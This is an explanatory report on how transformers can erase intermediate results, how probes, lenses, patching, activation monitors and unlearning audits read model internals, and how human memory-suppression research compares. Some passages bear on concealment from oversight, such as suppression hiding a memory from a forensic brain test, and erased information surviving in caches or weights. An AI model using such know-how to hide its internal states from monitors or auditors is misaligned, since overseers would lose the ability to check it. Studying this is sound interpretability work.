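# Active deletion of information inside neural networks, and what it means for concealment and oversight

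## How a transformer holds information and how observers read it

Active deletion occurs when one part of a neural network removes information that an earlier part put there. An observer may then be unable to tell whether the network deleted the information, never computed it, or still holds it but no longer uses it. Psychologists face the same difficulty with human memory, because a person who cannot recall something may have lost it or may only be unable to reach it. The difference matters in practice for language models because developers and outside evaluators now judge them partly by their internal states.

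In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", and it answered 49. The intermediate results, 21 and 42, were in neither the prompt nor the answer, but both appeared in a ranked readout of the model's internal state. 21 ranked first at around layer 71, 42 followed roughly eight layers later, and 49 ranked first only in the final layers. Suppose that some later component subtracts the model's representation of 21 once the network has used it. Whether an observer who looks afterwards can still find it depends on where a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, keeps its information.

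### The parts and the running sum

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that can run from hundreds of entries in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. This running vector, one per token position, is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, write the update for one layer in a form equivalent to

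$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \text{attention} + \text{MLP}$$

where $x_l$ is the stream as it enters layer $l$. After the last layer, a fixed matrix (the "unembedding") converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the model's prediction of the next token.

The attention term comes from several attention heads working in parallel. Each head computes a query from the current token's vector, and a key and a value from the vector of every token up to and including the current one. The better a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value the head adds to the current token's stream. Only attention heads move information between token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) acts on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Much of the model's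 feature transformation and fact retrieval happens in the MLPs.

A component "reads" the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and "writes" to the stream by adding its output.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that, because components write to the stream by addition, the stream at any layer is the original token vector plus everything that components have added so far. No component can directly delete a term from that sum, so if an early head has added a vector $v$, a later component can remove it only by adding $-v$. This report calls this erasure. $v$ remains in the sum if a later component writes new content along the same direction, or if the stream grows so large that $v$ becomes a small part of it. The second case does make $v$ fainter to all later components in most models, because they rescale the stream before each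 component reads it.

Transformers can erase information. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) gives a recipe for an MLP that cancels its entire input, using the identity $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = -x$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The recipe needs two hidden neurons for each dimension of the stream, and a typical MLP has four. However, it leaves out the rescaling step. A component that reads a rescaled stream no longer has access to the stream's original size, which makes exact cancellation much harder, so erasure in real models probably leaves something behind. Evidence that trained models erase comes from *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023), which describes heads in a four-layer model that consistently remove the output of earlier heads.

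Subtracting $v$ does not undo the effects $v$ has already had. As John Hewitt's note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains, the stream is a plain sum of contributions, but each contribution depends non-linearly on the ones before it. If the layers in between have used 21 to compute 42, subtracting the 21 leaves the 42 in the stream.

### Three places where information sits

A token's residual stream lasts for one pass through the layers. To see the stream at layer 71, an observer has to record it during the pass or run the same input again.

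The key-value cache lasts longer. A model generates text one token at a time, and each new token needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. The cache stores them for every token at every layer so that the system doesn't have to recompute them. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this store is redundant in the sense that one can discard the keys and values and recompute them without error, because those at each layer are fixed functions of the residual stream at that layer. In Gemma 3-4B, the cache takes 136 kilobytes per token, compared with 5 kilobytes for a single residual vector.

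The result still allows information to remain in the cache after a later layer removes it from the stream. The keys and values at layer 15 depend on the stream at layer 15, so a change to the stream at layer 20 comes too late to affect them. Say a component in layer 10 writes the number 21 and a component in layer 20 subtracts it perfectly. The final stream at that token no longer holds the number, but the model computed the cache entries for layers 11 to 20 while it was still there, and heads at later tokens can read those entries. *Curved Inference* (2025) points out that the stored state of earlier tokens stays frozen while the model processes new ones, so nothing later removes the number from those entries.

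In Gemma, a cache entry at one layer holds 2,048 numbers computed from a stream of 2,560, according to Qasim and colleagues, so some directions in the stream may leave little or no mark on the cache.

Information also spreads within the cache, from the token where it arose to the entries of later tokens. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, tested this by letting old entries drop out. They gave five models a text with a secret code near the beginning, followed by filler, and kept only the newest 512 cache positions. At the end they asked for the code and scored four candidate answers, so that guessing would succeed 25% of the time. They then looked at the point where the code's own entry had just become unavailable:

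| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100% |

The surviving entries held information about the code because they were computed while it was still in reach. When the researchers instead recomputed the last 512 positions from the raw text, accuracy fell to about chance. With a longer phrase introducing the code and eight more positions of distance, Mistral still scored 89% and Muse Glimmer 96%, while both Qwen models were near chance. The strength of the spread therefore varies by model, and where it is strong, removing a result from its original position does not remove it from the cache.

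The weights are the numbers in the matrices. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every user and every prompt until someone trains or edits the model again. They store whatever the model has learned about arithmetic or geography, even when nothing in the prompt calls it up. Erasing 21 from the stream therefore leaves the ability to add 4 and 17 untouched. A fact can also be absent from every activation an observer records and still be stored in the weights, and a later prompt could bring it out.

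### Reading the activations

The simplest tool is a linear probe. A researcher runs many inputs through the model, records the stream at a chosen layer, labels each recording $x$ (say, by whether the running total is above 20), and fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the score $w \cdot x + b$ is positive for one label and negative for the other. A standard function then turns the score into a probability.

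Take an invented stream of only three numbers, and a probe whose score is twice the first number, minus the second, minus 1.

| Moment | Stream | Score | Probability of "above 20" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sum | (0, 1, 5) | −2 | 0.12 |
| A component adds (2, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 5) | 2 | 0.88 |
| A later component subtracts all of it | (0, 1, 5) | −2 | 0.12 |
| Or it subtracts three quarters of it | (0.5, 1, 5) | −1 | 0.27 |

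After full subtraction, the stream is identical to one in which the sum never took place, so no probe could tell them apart at this position and layer. After partial subtraction, the same probe still answers "no", but this is wrong because some of the information remains. A new probe that multiplies the first number by 8 instead of 2 restores the score to 2 and the probability to 0.88. Real activations are noisy, and the noise would hide a small enough remainder, but the information may still be there when a probe no longer detects it.

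Barez and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible probe can also err in the other direction, because it may compute a property itself. In the arithmetic example, a probe that has learned to add might output 21 from a stream that contains only 4 and 17. One common check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels is only weak evidence that the stream contains the property.

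A probe finds only concepts its maker has labeled, but the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no labels. It applies the unembedding matrix directly to the stream at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers, and produces a ranked list of tokens. This assumes that middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one, and Hewitt's note argues that nothing in the architecture guarantees it. The Jacobian lens, which produced the readings of 21 and 42, is a refinement. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues estimated how a small change in the stream alters the model's later output, averaged this over a thousand prompts, and used the average to translate the stream before unembedding it. The lens still gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and it covers only concepts that fit in a single token. When 42 displaces 21 at the top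 of the list, the ranking alone doesn't show whether 21 was subtracted from the stream or only outranked.

Sparse autoencoders are based on the hypothesis that a model represents many more concepts than its stream has dimensions, each as a direction, with only a few active at once. The autoencoder, a small separate network, learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each recorded activation from a few of them, commonly between 32 and 150. Researchers then infer what each direction stands for from the texts that activate it most strongly, which can reveal concepts they weren't looking for. The rebuilt activation is only approximate, though, and could easily leave out a faint trace.

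All three instruments show what information an observer can recover from the activations, but not whether the model relies on it, since the residual stream can carry leftover information that no later layer uses. Activation patching tests for this reliance. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies a chosen piece of internal state from one run into the other, lets the computation continue, and measures how much the output changes.

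Gurnee and colleagues used a narrow version of this on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word does not appear in the prompt. Swapping the spider direction for the ant direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts like this one, such swaps redirected Claude Opus 4.5's answer 70% of the time. When the model processed a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when the question asked for a famous author in the passage's language. When the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap, which suggests that it was not using the readable information for that task. However, the model may hold the same information in a second form that the swap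 did not change.

Two practical tools use these methods. An activation monitor, often built from probes, checks a model's activations during use and flags signs of problems such as deception. After developers change a model's weights to remove knowledge, such as instructions for making a weapon, an unlearning audit tests whether the knowledge is gone or is still in the model but no longer appears in its answers.

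## How psychologists tell suppressed memories from overwritten ones

Long before language models existed, psychologists faced the unlearning auditor's problem of telling whether information has been erased or only suppressed. For most of that time, they could observe only what a person recalled, how quickly, and how much effort relearning the material took. They therefore designed experiments in which rival explanations of the same memory failure would lead to different results.

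### Decay, interference and inhibition

Decay weakens memories over time unless a person rehearses them, regardless of what else the person learns. In interference, other memories cause the loss. New material may overwrite the old, or both may survive and compete when a cue calls for one of them. In inhibition, a control process in the brain makes a particular memory harder to reach because it is unwanted or in the way. Beg, Aalilil and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Forgetting*, add retrieval failure, in which the information is still stored but the cues at recall do not match those at learning.

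For about a century, researchers concentrated on passive causes of forgetting, such as decay and interference. *Neural mechanisms of motivated forgetting* (Anderson and Hanslmayr, 2014) connects this focus with the common assumption that forgetting is a bad outcome nobody would bring about on purpose.

If a memory is lost through decay, the loss should grow with the delay. If it is lost through interference, the loss should grow with the amount and similarity of the other material, and where the memories only compete at recall, a different cue should bring the lost one back. If it is lost through inhibition, the loss should grow with the number of times the person has stopped the memory from coming to mind, and it should appear with any cue.

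In this literature, "suppression" refers to a person's attempt to keep something out of mind. A "suppressed" word in an experiment is one that the experimenter told the participant not to think about, and it is an open question whether the word remains stored.

### Savings

Relearning can reveal a memory that a person cannot recall. Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German psychologist who published his experiments in 1885, learned lists of meaningless syllables until he could recite them, waited, and then timed how long he needed to learn them again. The saving in time gives the measure its name:

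$$\text{savings} = \frac{T_1 - T_2}{T_1} \times 100\%$$

where $T_1$ is the time to learn the list at first and $T_2$ is the time to relearn it.

Suppose someone takes 20 minutes to learn a list of syllables. A month later the person cannot recall any of it but relearns it in 16 minutes. Savings are (20 − 16) / 20, or 20%. If a new list of equal difficulty still takes 20 minutes, practice at learning syllables cannot explain the four minutes saved, so something from the old list must have survived. If the new list also takes 16 minutes, the person has become better at the task. Ebbinghaus's savings were about a third after one day and about a fifth after a month.

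Savings, meaning faster relearning than for new material, are evidence that something remains stored, but they do not show why recall failed. They should appear whether a memory has partly decayed, is blocked by competing memories or has been inhibited by the person. Only complete loss predicts no savings, and a test that finds none could still have missed a small remnant. Researchers now retrain language models on supposedly unlearned material to check whether any of it remains stored.

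### The think/no-think task

Michael Anderson and Collin Green introduced the think/no-think task in 2001 to test whether stopping retrieval itself causes forgetting. Wessel, Albers and colleagues (2020), in *A multiverse analysis of early attempts to replicate memory suppression*, describe the original version, which has three phases:

1. The participant studies pairs of unrelated words, such as "braid – doll", until they can recall at least half of the second words when they see the first.
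2. The screen shows some of the first words alone, up to 16 times each. For some of these cues, the participant has to say the partner aloud. For others, they have to keep the partner out of awareness. The remaining pairs serve as a baseline, and their cues do not appear in this phase.
3. The participant sees every cue again and has to recall every partner, including the ones they tried to keep out of mind.

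The baseline pairs are as old as the suppressed pairs, so decay should affect both equally. Participants have practiced neither. If they recall fewer suppressed words than baseline words, something about the suppression attempts must have impaired their recall. Anderson and Green found this difference, and it grew with the number of attempts. Nardo and Anderson (2024) report in *Everything you ever wanted to know about the Think/No-Think task* that the difference persists when experimenters reward accurate recall, so participants are probably not just holding the words back.

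Hellerstedt, Johansson and Anderson (2016), in *Tracking the intrusion of unwanted memories into awareness with event-related potentials*, ran a version of the experiment with 32 Swedish speakers while recording EEG, the brain's electrical activity at the scalp. They told participants the experiment was about attention, so nobody would expect a memory test. A green cue meant "think of the partner" and a red cue meant "keep it out of mind", with 24 pairs of each kind in eight rounds. After each trial, participants reported whether the partner had come to mind never, briefly or often.

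In the surprise test, participants recalled 95% of the baseline words, 94.5% of the words they had practiced and 89.7% of the suppressed words. These figures count only the pairs that a participant had learned, about 80% of the total. The gap of 5.3 percentage points between baseline and suppressed words therefore comes to roughly one word out of 19 per person. It is statistically reliable (p = 0.014) but small. Baseline recall was nearly perfect, so practice had almost no room to improve recall.

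Unwanted words came to mind less often in the second half of the task than in the first, and people whose intrusions fell more steeply also forgot more. EEG recordings showed a response between 0.3 and 0.45 seconds after a red cue, which the researchers interpret as the partner word becoming active again. The response was about as strong when participants said that nothing had come to mind as when they reported an intrusion. If that interpretation is right, a memory can become partly active without the person noticing.

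Recall scores also don't show how participants keep a word out of mind. They can stop retrieval and leave the mind blank, which researchers call direct suppression, or they can think of something else. Nardo and Anderson explain that the two strategies cause similar amounts of forgetting but have different effects on the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form and retrieve memories of events. Direct suppression lowers hippocampal activity, while thinking of something else leaves it unchanged or raises it.

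### A cue the participant has never seen

The gap between suppressed and baseline words still does not prove inhibition. Someone who has learned "statue – paint" and has to avoid "paint" might think of "liberty" every time "statue" appears, and "liberty" then interferes with recalling "paint" in the final test. Repeated avoidance could also weaken the link from "statue" to "paint". Psychologists call this unlearning, a narrower sense than the word has for language models. Under either explanation, the memory of "paint" itself is intact.

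Anderson and Green therefore added a test with an independent cue. Instead of "statue", the experimenter gives a related word that was not in the study phase, such as "brush", and the first letter of the answer (van Schie, Fawcett and Anderson, 2023, *On the role of inhibition in suppression-induced forgetting*).

| What suppression does | Recall from "statue" | Recall from "brush – p" |
|---|---|---|
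| Builds up competing thoughts | Worse | Unaffected |
| Weakens the link from cue to target | Worse | Unaffected |
| Inhibits the target itself | Worse | Worse |
| Attaches a new response to the target | Worse | Worse |

The last row comes from a challenge by Tomlinson and colleagues in 2009. They added a condition in which participants merely pressed the Enter key when they saw a cue. These participants forgot the partner words about as much as after suppression, even when tested with new cues. Tomlinson and colleagues proposed that the cue brings up an incomplete version of the target, and that whatever the person does at that moment becomes attached to it and later obstructs recall, whichever cue is used. This would be interference that looks like inhibition. It is closer to overwriting than the other interference accounts are, because it changes the target's own record.

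Van Schie and colleagues noticed that, unusually, participants in that experiment had to learn by trial and error, over 19 rounds, which cues called for a key press. A participant might start to recall the word, remember making a mistake on that cue and stop, which would be suppressing retrieval without being told to. Key presses again caused forgetting when van Schie and colleagues kept the trial and error, but not when the color of the cue showed whether to press a key. Suppression caused forgetting in both versions. This is good evidence against the attachment account as a general explanation, though Anderson, one of the three authors, co-invented the suppression task.

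### How well the effect replicates

In 2012, Anderson and Huddleston reviewed 32 articles and all the data from Anderson's laboratory. They found that suppression lowered healthy participants' recall by 8% with the original cue and by 6% with a new one. Bulevich and colleagues had reported in 2006 that they could not replicate the effect, and Wessel and colleagues also failed to find it in two samples, of 49 and 36 people, which they left unpublished for years.

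Wessel and colleagues reported two previously unpublished samples from the think/no-think task and reanalyzed two they had already published, of 68 and 80 people. Researchers using this task have to decide how to handle outliers and skewed scores and which background factors to include, so the team ran every reasonable combination of these choices. With the original cue, the forgetting effect was statistically significant in all analyses for two samples, in some for a third, and in only one for the fourth. With new cues it was mostly not significant, which they regard as a problem for the inhibition account.

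A larger study also failed to find the effect. In *Suppression-induced forgetting*, Wiechert, Loewy and colleagues (2023) fixed their methods in advance and tested 150 people over video calls. Recall of suppressed and baseline words differed by 0.03 standard deviations with the original cue and 0.06 with a new one, where 0.2 would count as small. With the original cue, the data were about eight times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one; with the new cue, they were about six times as likely. Nardo and Anderson report that the same team later found the effect in the laboratory with an identical procedure. But other teams have found it online, so the video calls don't fully explain the failure.

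In 2021, Stramaccia and colleagues pooled 96 effects from 25 studies. Later papers quote different figures from this meta-analysis, which cover different subsets of the studies. Nardo and Anderson give an effect of 0.66 standard deviations for healthy people with direct suppression instructions, and 0.17 for people with psychological disorders or high scores on related traits. Wiechert and colleagues give an average of 0.31 with the original cue. There are some signs that null results are missing from the data on healthy groups, and too few studies used new cues to calculate an average for them.

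The review *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (Niczyporuk, December 2025) concludes that the forgetting effect replicates relatively well but is less robust with new cues. *Tracing memory suppression and transformation* (Nair and Reddy, 2026) lists inhibitory control only as the "presumed mechanism". A replication led by both proponents and skeptics, with about 4,000 people from 21 countries, was still under way when Niczyporuk wrote the review.

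Based on this evidence, suppression probably makes a memory somewhat harder to reach from the cue a person practiced with. There is less evidence that it weakens the memory itself, and the task does not show that anything is permanently lost. Anderson and Hanslmayr cite one study in which the forgetting lasted at least 24 hours and other evidence that it may fade after a week. If people can recall the words again without further study, the words were still stored.

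### White bears

Experiments by the psychologist Daniel Wegner, which began in the 1980s, seem to show that suppressing a thought makes it come back more often later. As Niczyporuk describes the procedure, participants spend several minutes thinking about whatever they like and signal each time a white bear comes to mind. One group then has to suppress the thought, while a control group does not. Finally, everyone may think freely again. The suppressing group usually reports fewer white bears while it is trying, but more than the control group afterwards, an increase known as the rebound effect.

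Wegner attributed the return of suppressed thoughts to two mental processes. One looks for other things to think about, which takes effort. The other scans for signs of the unwanted thought with little effort, which keeps that thought close to awareness. When the person stops trying or becomes distracted, only the scanning continues, and the thought returns. One rival explanation is that participants told not to think about white bears may conclude from their failures that they must want to.

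The rebound effect replicates less well than suppression-induced forgetting. Three meta-analyses found a small to medium effect on average, but between 18% and 46% of the individual results were in the opposite direction. In the meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, the effect was no longer significant after they corrected for small-study bias. The success during the suppression phase remained significant after that correction, although a demanding second task can reverse it.

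The two procedures also differ so much that their results need not conflict:

| | White bear | Think/no-think |
|---|---|---|
| What the person avoids | One thought, which the instructions name | A dozen or more learned words, which the instructions do not name |
| Length of one attempt | Several minutes | A few seconds, many times over |
| What the researcher counts | How often the thought comes to mind | Whether the person can recall the word on request |

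Anderson and Huddleston think the main problem with white-bear experiments is that they name the thought to be avoided, so a person has to remember "white bear" to know what to avoid. Niczyporuk objects that people can avoid the thought anyway, at least while they are trying. The measures also differ, since a thought could come to mind more often when a person is idle and still be no easier to recall on request. Researchers have since given language models similar instructions.

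### Forgetting through selective recall and on instruction

Two older procedures produce forgetting with less effort from the participant. In retrieval-induced forgetting, people study items from several categories, such as fruits, and then practice recalling only some of the fruits. They later recall the unpracticed fruits less well than items from categories they did not practice at all. The usual explanation is that the brain inhibits memories of the unpracticed fruits during practice. Nair and Reddy point out that the same result could come from stronger items blocking weaker ones, from interference, or from a change of mental context. Potter, Huszar and Huber (2018), in *Does inhibition cause forgetting after selective retrieval?*, reanalyzed evidence for inhibition and failed to replicate it.

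In directed forgetting, the experimenter tells people to forget something they have just seen. When the instruction follows a single word, people may stop rehearsing the word and let it fade. However, Anderson and Hanslmayr describe experiments in which participants responded more slowly to a second task after "forget" than after "remember". This suggests an active process, because dropping a word should take less effort than rehearsing it. When the instruction follows a whole list, people recall that list less well and the next list better. Researchers generally think the first list is still in memory but harder to reach. An instruction that shifts people's mental context without mentioning forgetting has a similar effect.

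### Removing an item from working memory

All of these experiments concern long-term memory. Clearing working memory, which holds the few items a person is currently using, is a different task. *Interference control in working memory* presents evidence that tests of removal and tests of inhibition measure separate abilities.

Kim, Smolker and colleagues (2020), in *Changes to information in working memory depend on distinct removal operations*, scanned the brains of 50 people with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood flow. Participants saw a picture of a face, a fruit or a scene for about three seconds, then received an instruction to maintain the picture in mind, replace it with another, suppress it, or clear their minds of all thought. The researchers had trained classifiers on scans from a separate task to recognize which category a person was looking at. The classifiers work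 much like the linear probes that researchers train on a model's activations.

According to the classifiers, the picture faded most after "replace", less after "clear" and least after "suppress", when the readings were close to those for "maintain". But such a decoder mainly detects what a person is attending to. Earlier work had shown that an item it can't detect may still be in working memory, because the item becomes detectable again when the person turns their attention back to it.

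Kim and colleagues therefore also looked at the next picture. If a face is still in working memory, the brain's response to a second face should be less distinct than its response to a fruit. They found this interference equally after "maintain", "replace" and "clear", but not after "suppress", when people encoded a related picture slightly better than an unrelated one. This suggests that suppression was the most effective way to remove a picture, although it looked the least effective when judged by the decoder alone. The researchers suspect that people have to keep an item in focus to target it. Erasure in a transformer has a similar requirement, because a component must read what an earlier one wrote before it can subtract it.

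The paper describes suppression as expunging the item, which goes too far. In a follow-up, 208 people had to say whether a picture had appeared at the start of the trial. They were about 95% accurate, with no significant differences between the instructions. They recognized a suppressed picture only about 17 milliseconds more slowly than one they had not had to manipulate. They had therefore not lost the suppressed picture, though they may have recognized it from long-term memory.

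*EEG Correlates of Active Removal from Working Memory* (Shan and Postle, 2025) compares active removal with simply letting an item go. Shan and Postle had 25 people remember the tilt of two striped patterns. A cue then marked the one that might come up in the test, which made the other irrelevant. After seeing a third pattern, participants reproduced the tilt of either the marked pattern or the third one. In some blocks, the third pattern always appeared where the irrelevant one had been. Shan and Postle reasoned that this conflict would push people to remove the irrelevant pattern actively, although they never told anyone to do so.

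They then estimated how much the irrelevant pattern still influenced recall of the third, on a scale where zero means no influence. Without the conflict, the estimate was 0.25, so a trace remained. With the conflict, it was −0.10, as if the conflict had made tilts close to the unwanted one less familiar. The two conditions clearly differed, although −0.10 on its own was not reliably below zero. Shan and Postle think the brain turns down the sensitivity of the visual circuits that respond to the unwanted tilt.

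If so, active removal can overshoot and leave its own trace. The same could happen in a residual stream. If an earlier component adds a vector $v$ and a later one subtracts $1.2v$, then $-0.2v$ remains in the stream. A sufficiently sensitive probe could read the original content from this remainder, with the sign reversed.

The EEG evidence for this mechanism is weaker. Waves of activity running from the front of the brain to the back were stronger in the conflict blocks, which is consistent with a control signal traveling to the visual areas. However, they were already stronger about 0.7 seconds before the cue showed which pattern to drop, so part of the difference may reflect preparation or general effort. The brain also responded less to a meaningless flash in the conflict blocks, which would be expected if visual circuits had become less sensitive. But every participant did the conflict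 blocks last, and the response to the flash changed over the first three blocks and then leveled off, which looks like an effect of practice. A second measure of the response showed no such trend, but the difference between conditions on that measure fell just short of significance (p = 0.059).

Removal should also free capacity for the items that remain. *Removing information from working memory with a delay* describes four experiments by Dames and Oberauer in which people saw up to six words and learned after each one whether they could forget it. The words they could forget became less accessible, and memory for the others improved. Shan and Postle saw no such benefit for the pattern that participants had to keep. The average error was 15.2 degrees with the conflict and 15.7 without it, a difference that was not significant.

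### Hiding a memory from a brain-based test

Some forensic tests use brain activity to detect whether a person recognizes details of a crime. The examiner shows these details among irrelevant ones and looks for a response that familiar, meaningful items usually trigger. Bergström and colleagues reported in 2013 that people who had committed a mock crime could weaken this response by suppressing their memory of it. Some suppressed it well enough to appear innocent, but others did not.

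In 2015, Hu and colleagues reported another mock-crime experiment in which suppression made guilty participants' standard response indistinguishable from that of innocent participants, but a later, slower brain wave still separated the two groups. Ward and Rosenfeld reported in 2017 that suppression failed against a different version of the test. Suppression can therefore hide a memory from one measurement while the memory remains stored, and the effort of suppressing it may itself be detectable.

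### Human memory and the network's stores

Working memory corresponds roughly to the residual stream, since both hold intermediate results during a task. Long-term memory corresponds to the weights. A model that removes 21 from the stream after using it is therefore like a person who removes a picture from working memory. A model that has a fact in its weights but does not state it is more like a participant in the think/no-think task.

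The key-value cache has no exact counterpart in human memory. A participant who studies the word pair "braid – doll" has it in long-term memory within minutes, whereas a model that reads the pair in its prompt stores it only in the cache. Like long-term memory, the cache outlasts the moment of processing, but its entries don't change with time and use as human memories do.

The comparison also fails for the effects of suppression. Recall strengthens a human memory, and repeated suppression may weaken it. A model with fixed weights could withhold a fact repeatedly without changing how it is stored. Within one conversation, earlier refusals can influence later answers, but only through the text and the cache.

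Decay has no close counterpart either, since nothing in a residual stream weakens merely with time. A vector can become faint relative to a growing stream, but how faint depends on how much other components write, which is closer to interference. People also gain by dropping an item from working memory because they can hold only a few. A stream can have thousands of dimensions at every token position, so it is less obvious what a model would gain from clearing one intermediate result.

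Researchers who study networks have one large advantage over psychologists, because they can run a model twice on the same input and switch off a single component in the second run. Any difference between the two runs then comes from that component. Psychologists cannot test the same person twice from an identical starting state, once with suppression and once without, so the think/no-think task has to use other words as its baseline.

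## What it takes for information in a network to be deleted

Saying that a network has deleted information could mean any of three things. Under strict deletion, no method could recover the information from what remains, however much computing time it used. Under deletion for a class of readers, no method of a stated kind, such as a linear probe, can recover it, but other methods might. Under disuse, the information may still be there, but altering it would no longer change the network's behavior.

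Strict deletion implies the other two, but neither of them implies strict deletion. When Claude continued a Spanish passage, "Spanish" stayed readable but apparently unused, which looks like disuse without deletion. Conversely, a network's MLPs are nonlinear, so they may use information that no linear probe can read. In audits of unlearning, there is also a gap between what a probe can read and what memorized text a model can still recite.

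### Different prompts leave different states

Strict deletion appears to be rare in activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost surely leave a transformer in different states. This is surprising because some parts of a transformer merge different inputs. Normalization, for example, maps a vector and twice that vector to nearly the same result.

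The theorem covers transformers in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. Every component must be real-analytic, meaning it equals a power series near each point. The activation function GELU qualifies, but ReLU does not because it has a corner at zero. The initial weights must come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, and training must use finitely many gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one, any two different prompts $s$ and $s'$ produce different final states $r(s)$ and $r(s')$ at their last tokens.

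For the proof, take two prompts and treat the squared distance between their final states as a function of the weights $\theta$:

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

This function is real-analytic because all its components are. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. A single choice of weights that separates the two prompts shows that the function is not zero everywhere. If the prompts differ in their last token, weights that pass this token's embedding straight through will separate them. If they differ only earlier, one attention head can copy the first differing token to the end. The probability that random initial weights make the two prompts collide is therefore zero. Since there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, the probability that any pair collides is also zero.

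Training has zero probability of moving the weights into the set where prompts collide. Each gradient step is also a real-analytic map, and outside a set without volume it does not flatten the space of weights, so it cannot map a region with volume into a set that has none. For example, prompts would collide if a layer cancelled its entire input, but that requires exact weight values.

The theorem sets no minimum distance between states, so two of them could differ only in the tenth decimal place. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore also searched trained models for collisions. They compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found none. In the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart. For two smaller models, they took the ten prompts with the closest states and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. They compared 343 billion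 pairs per model and again found no collisions.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the proof to every layer and to other smooth training methods, such as the widely used optimizer Adam. Gradient clipping and low-precision training, both common in practice, remain outside it. For real models, the case therefore rests largely on the searches.

### Recovering the prompt

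Nikolaou and colleagues also built a recovery algorithm, SIPIT, which needs the model's weights and the states at every token position of one layer. It works from left to right, because each state depends only on the tokens up to its position. At each position, it runs candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces the recorded state, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. Gradients suggest which candidates to try first. Recovery tolerates noise of up to half the distance between the two closest candidates.

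On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from the states of GPT-2 Small. It took 28 seconds per prompt on average, compared with 3,890 seconds when the researchers tried candidates in random order.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) tests a slower method that also needs the weights and the states at all positions. It searches among continuous vectors and picks a token only at the end of each search. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly from GPT-2's last layer with standard settings, and 97.5% with more steps and a longer list of candidates. Most failures involved common function words. After a wrong token, the mismatch between predicted and recorded states jumps by orders of magnitude, so an observer can tell that recovery has failed without knowing the prompt.

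Other methods need less access but recover less. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes a decoder that reconstructs the approximate meaning of a prompt from a single state of Llama 3.2 1B, a vector of 2,048 numbers. Its training data came from 2.68 million prompts. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) use no internal states. They train a second model to predict text backwards. Given one response, this model generates prompts that would lead to a similar response.

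| What the observer has | What the observer can recover |
|---|---|
| The weights and the states at every position of one layer | The exact prompt |
| The weights and the last token's state | The exact prompt in principle, by trying all possible prompts |
| The last token's state and a trained decoder | The approximate meaning |
| One text response and a trained inverse model | A prompt that would lead to a similar response |

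### From the prompt to every intermediate result

With fixed weights, everything a network computes at a given token is a function of the context $s$, which includes any text the model has already written. If only one context could have produced the state $r(s)$, that state also determines any intermediate result $g(s)$, because an observer could in principle work back from $r(s)$ to $s$ and then compute $g(s)$.

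Some attention heads roughly subtract the output of earlier heads. If a later component did this perfectly to the 21 in the earlier prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the final state would still differ from the state that any other prompt would leave, so it would still identify the 4 and the 17, and therefore the 21. An observer with the weights could also rerun the prompt and record the 21 in the middle layers, before the subtraction. Strict deletion would require prompts with different sums to end in the same state.

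This shows less than it may seem to, because the prompt also determines the 21, and we wouldn't say that a sheet of paper with "4 + 17" on it contains the answer. An observer who recovers the prompt and adds the numbers has repeated the network's computation. The 21 is recoverable in this sense whether the network kept it, subtracted it or never computed it, so strict deletion does little to distinguish these cases. Erasure changes how much computation it takes to recover the result from the state.

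The argument also has limits. An observer can recover only the text up to a state's own token, and needs the whole vector to do it, since many prompts may look the same in a few chosen directions or in a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. The theorem also covers only activations under fixed weights. A fact about geography depends on what the model has learned as well as on the prompt, so changing the weights could in principle delete it strictly.

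### Precision and computing cost

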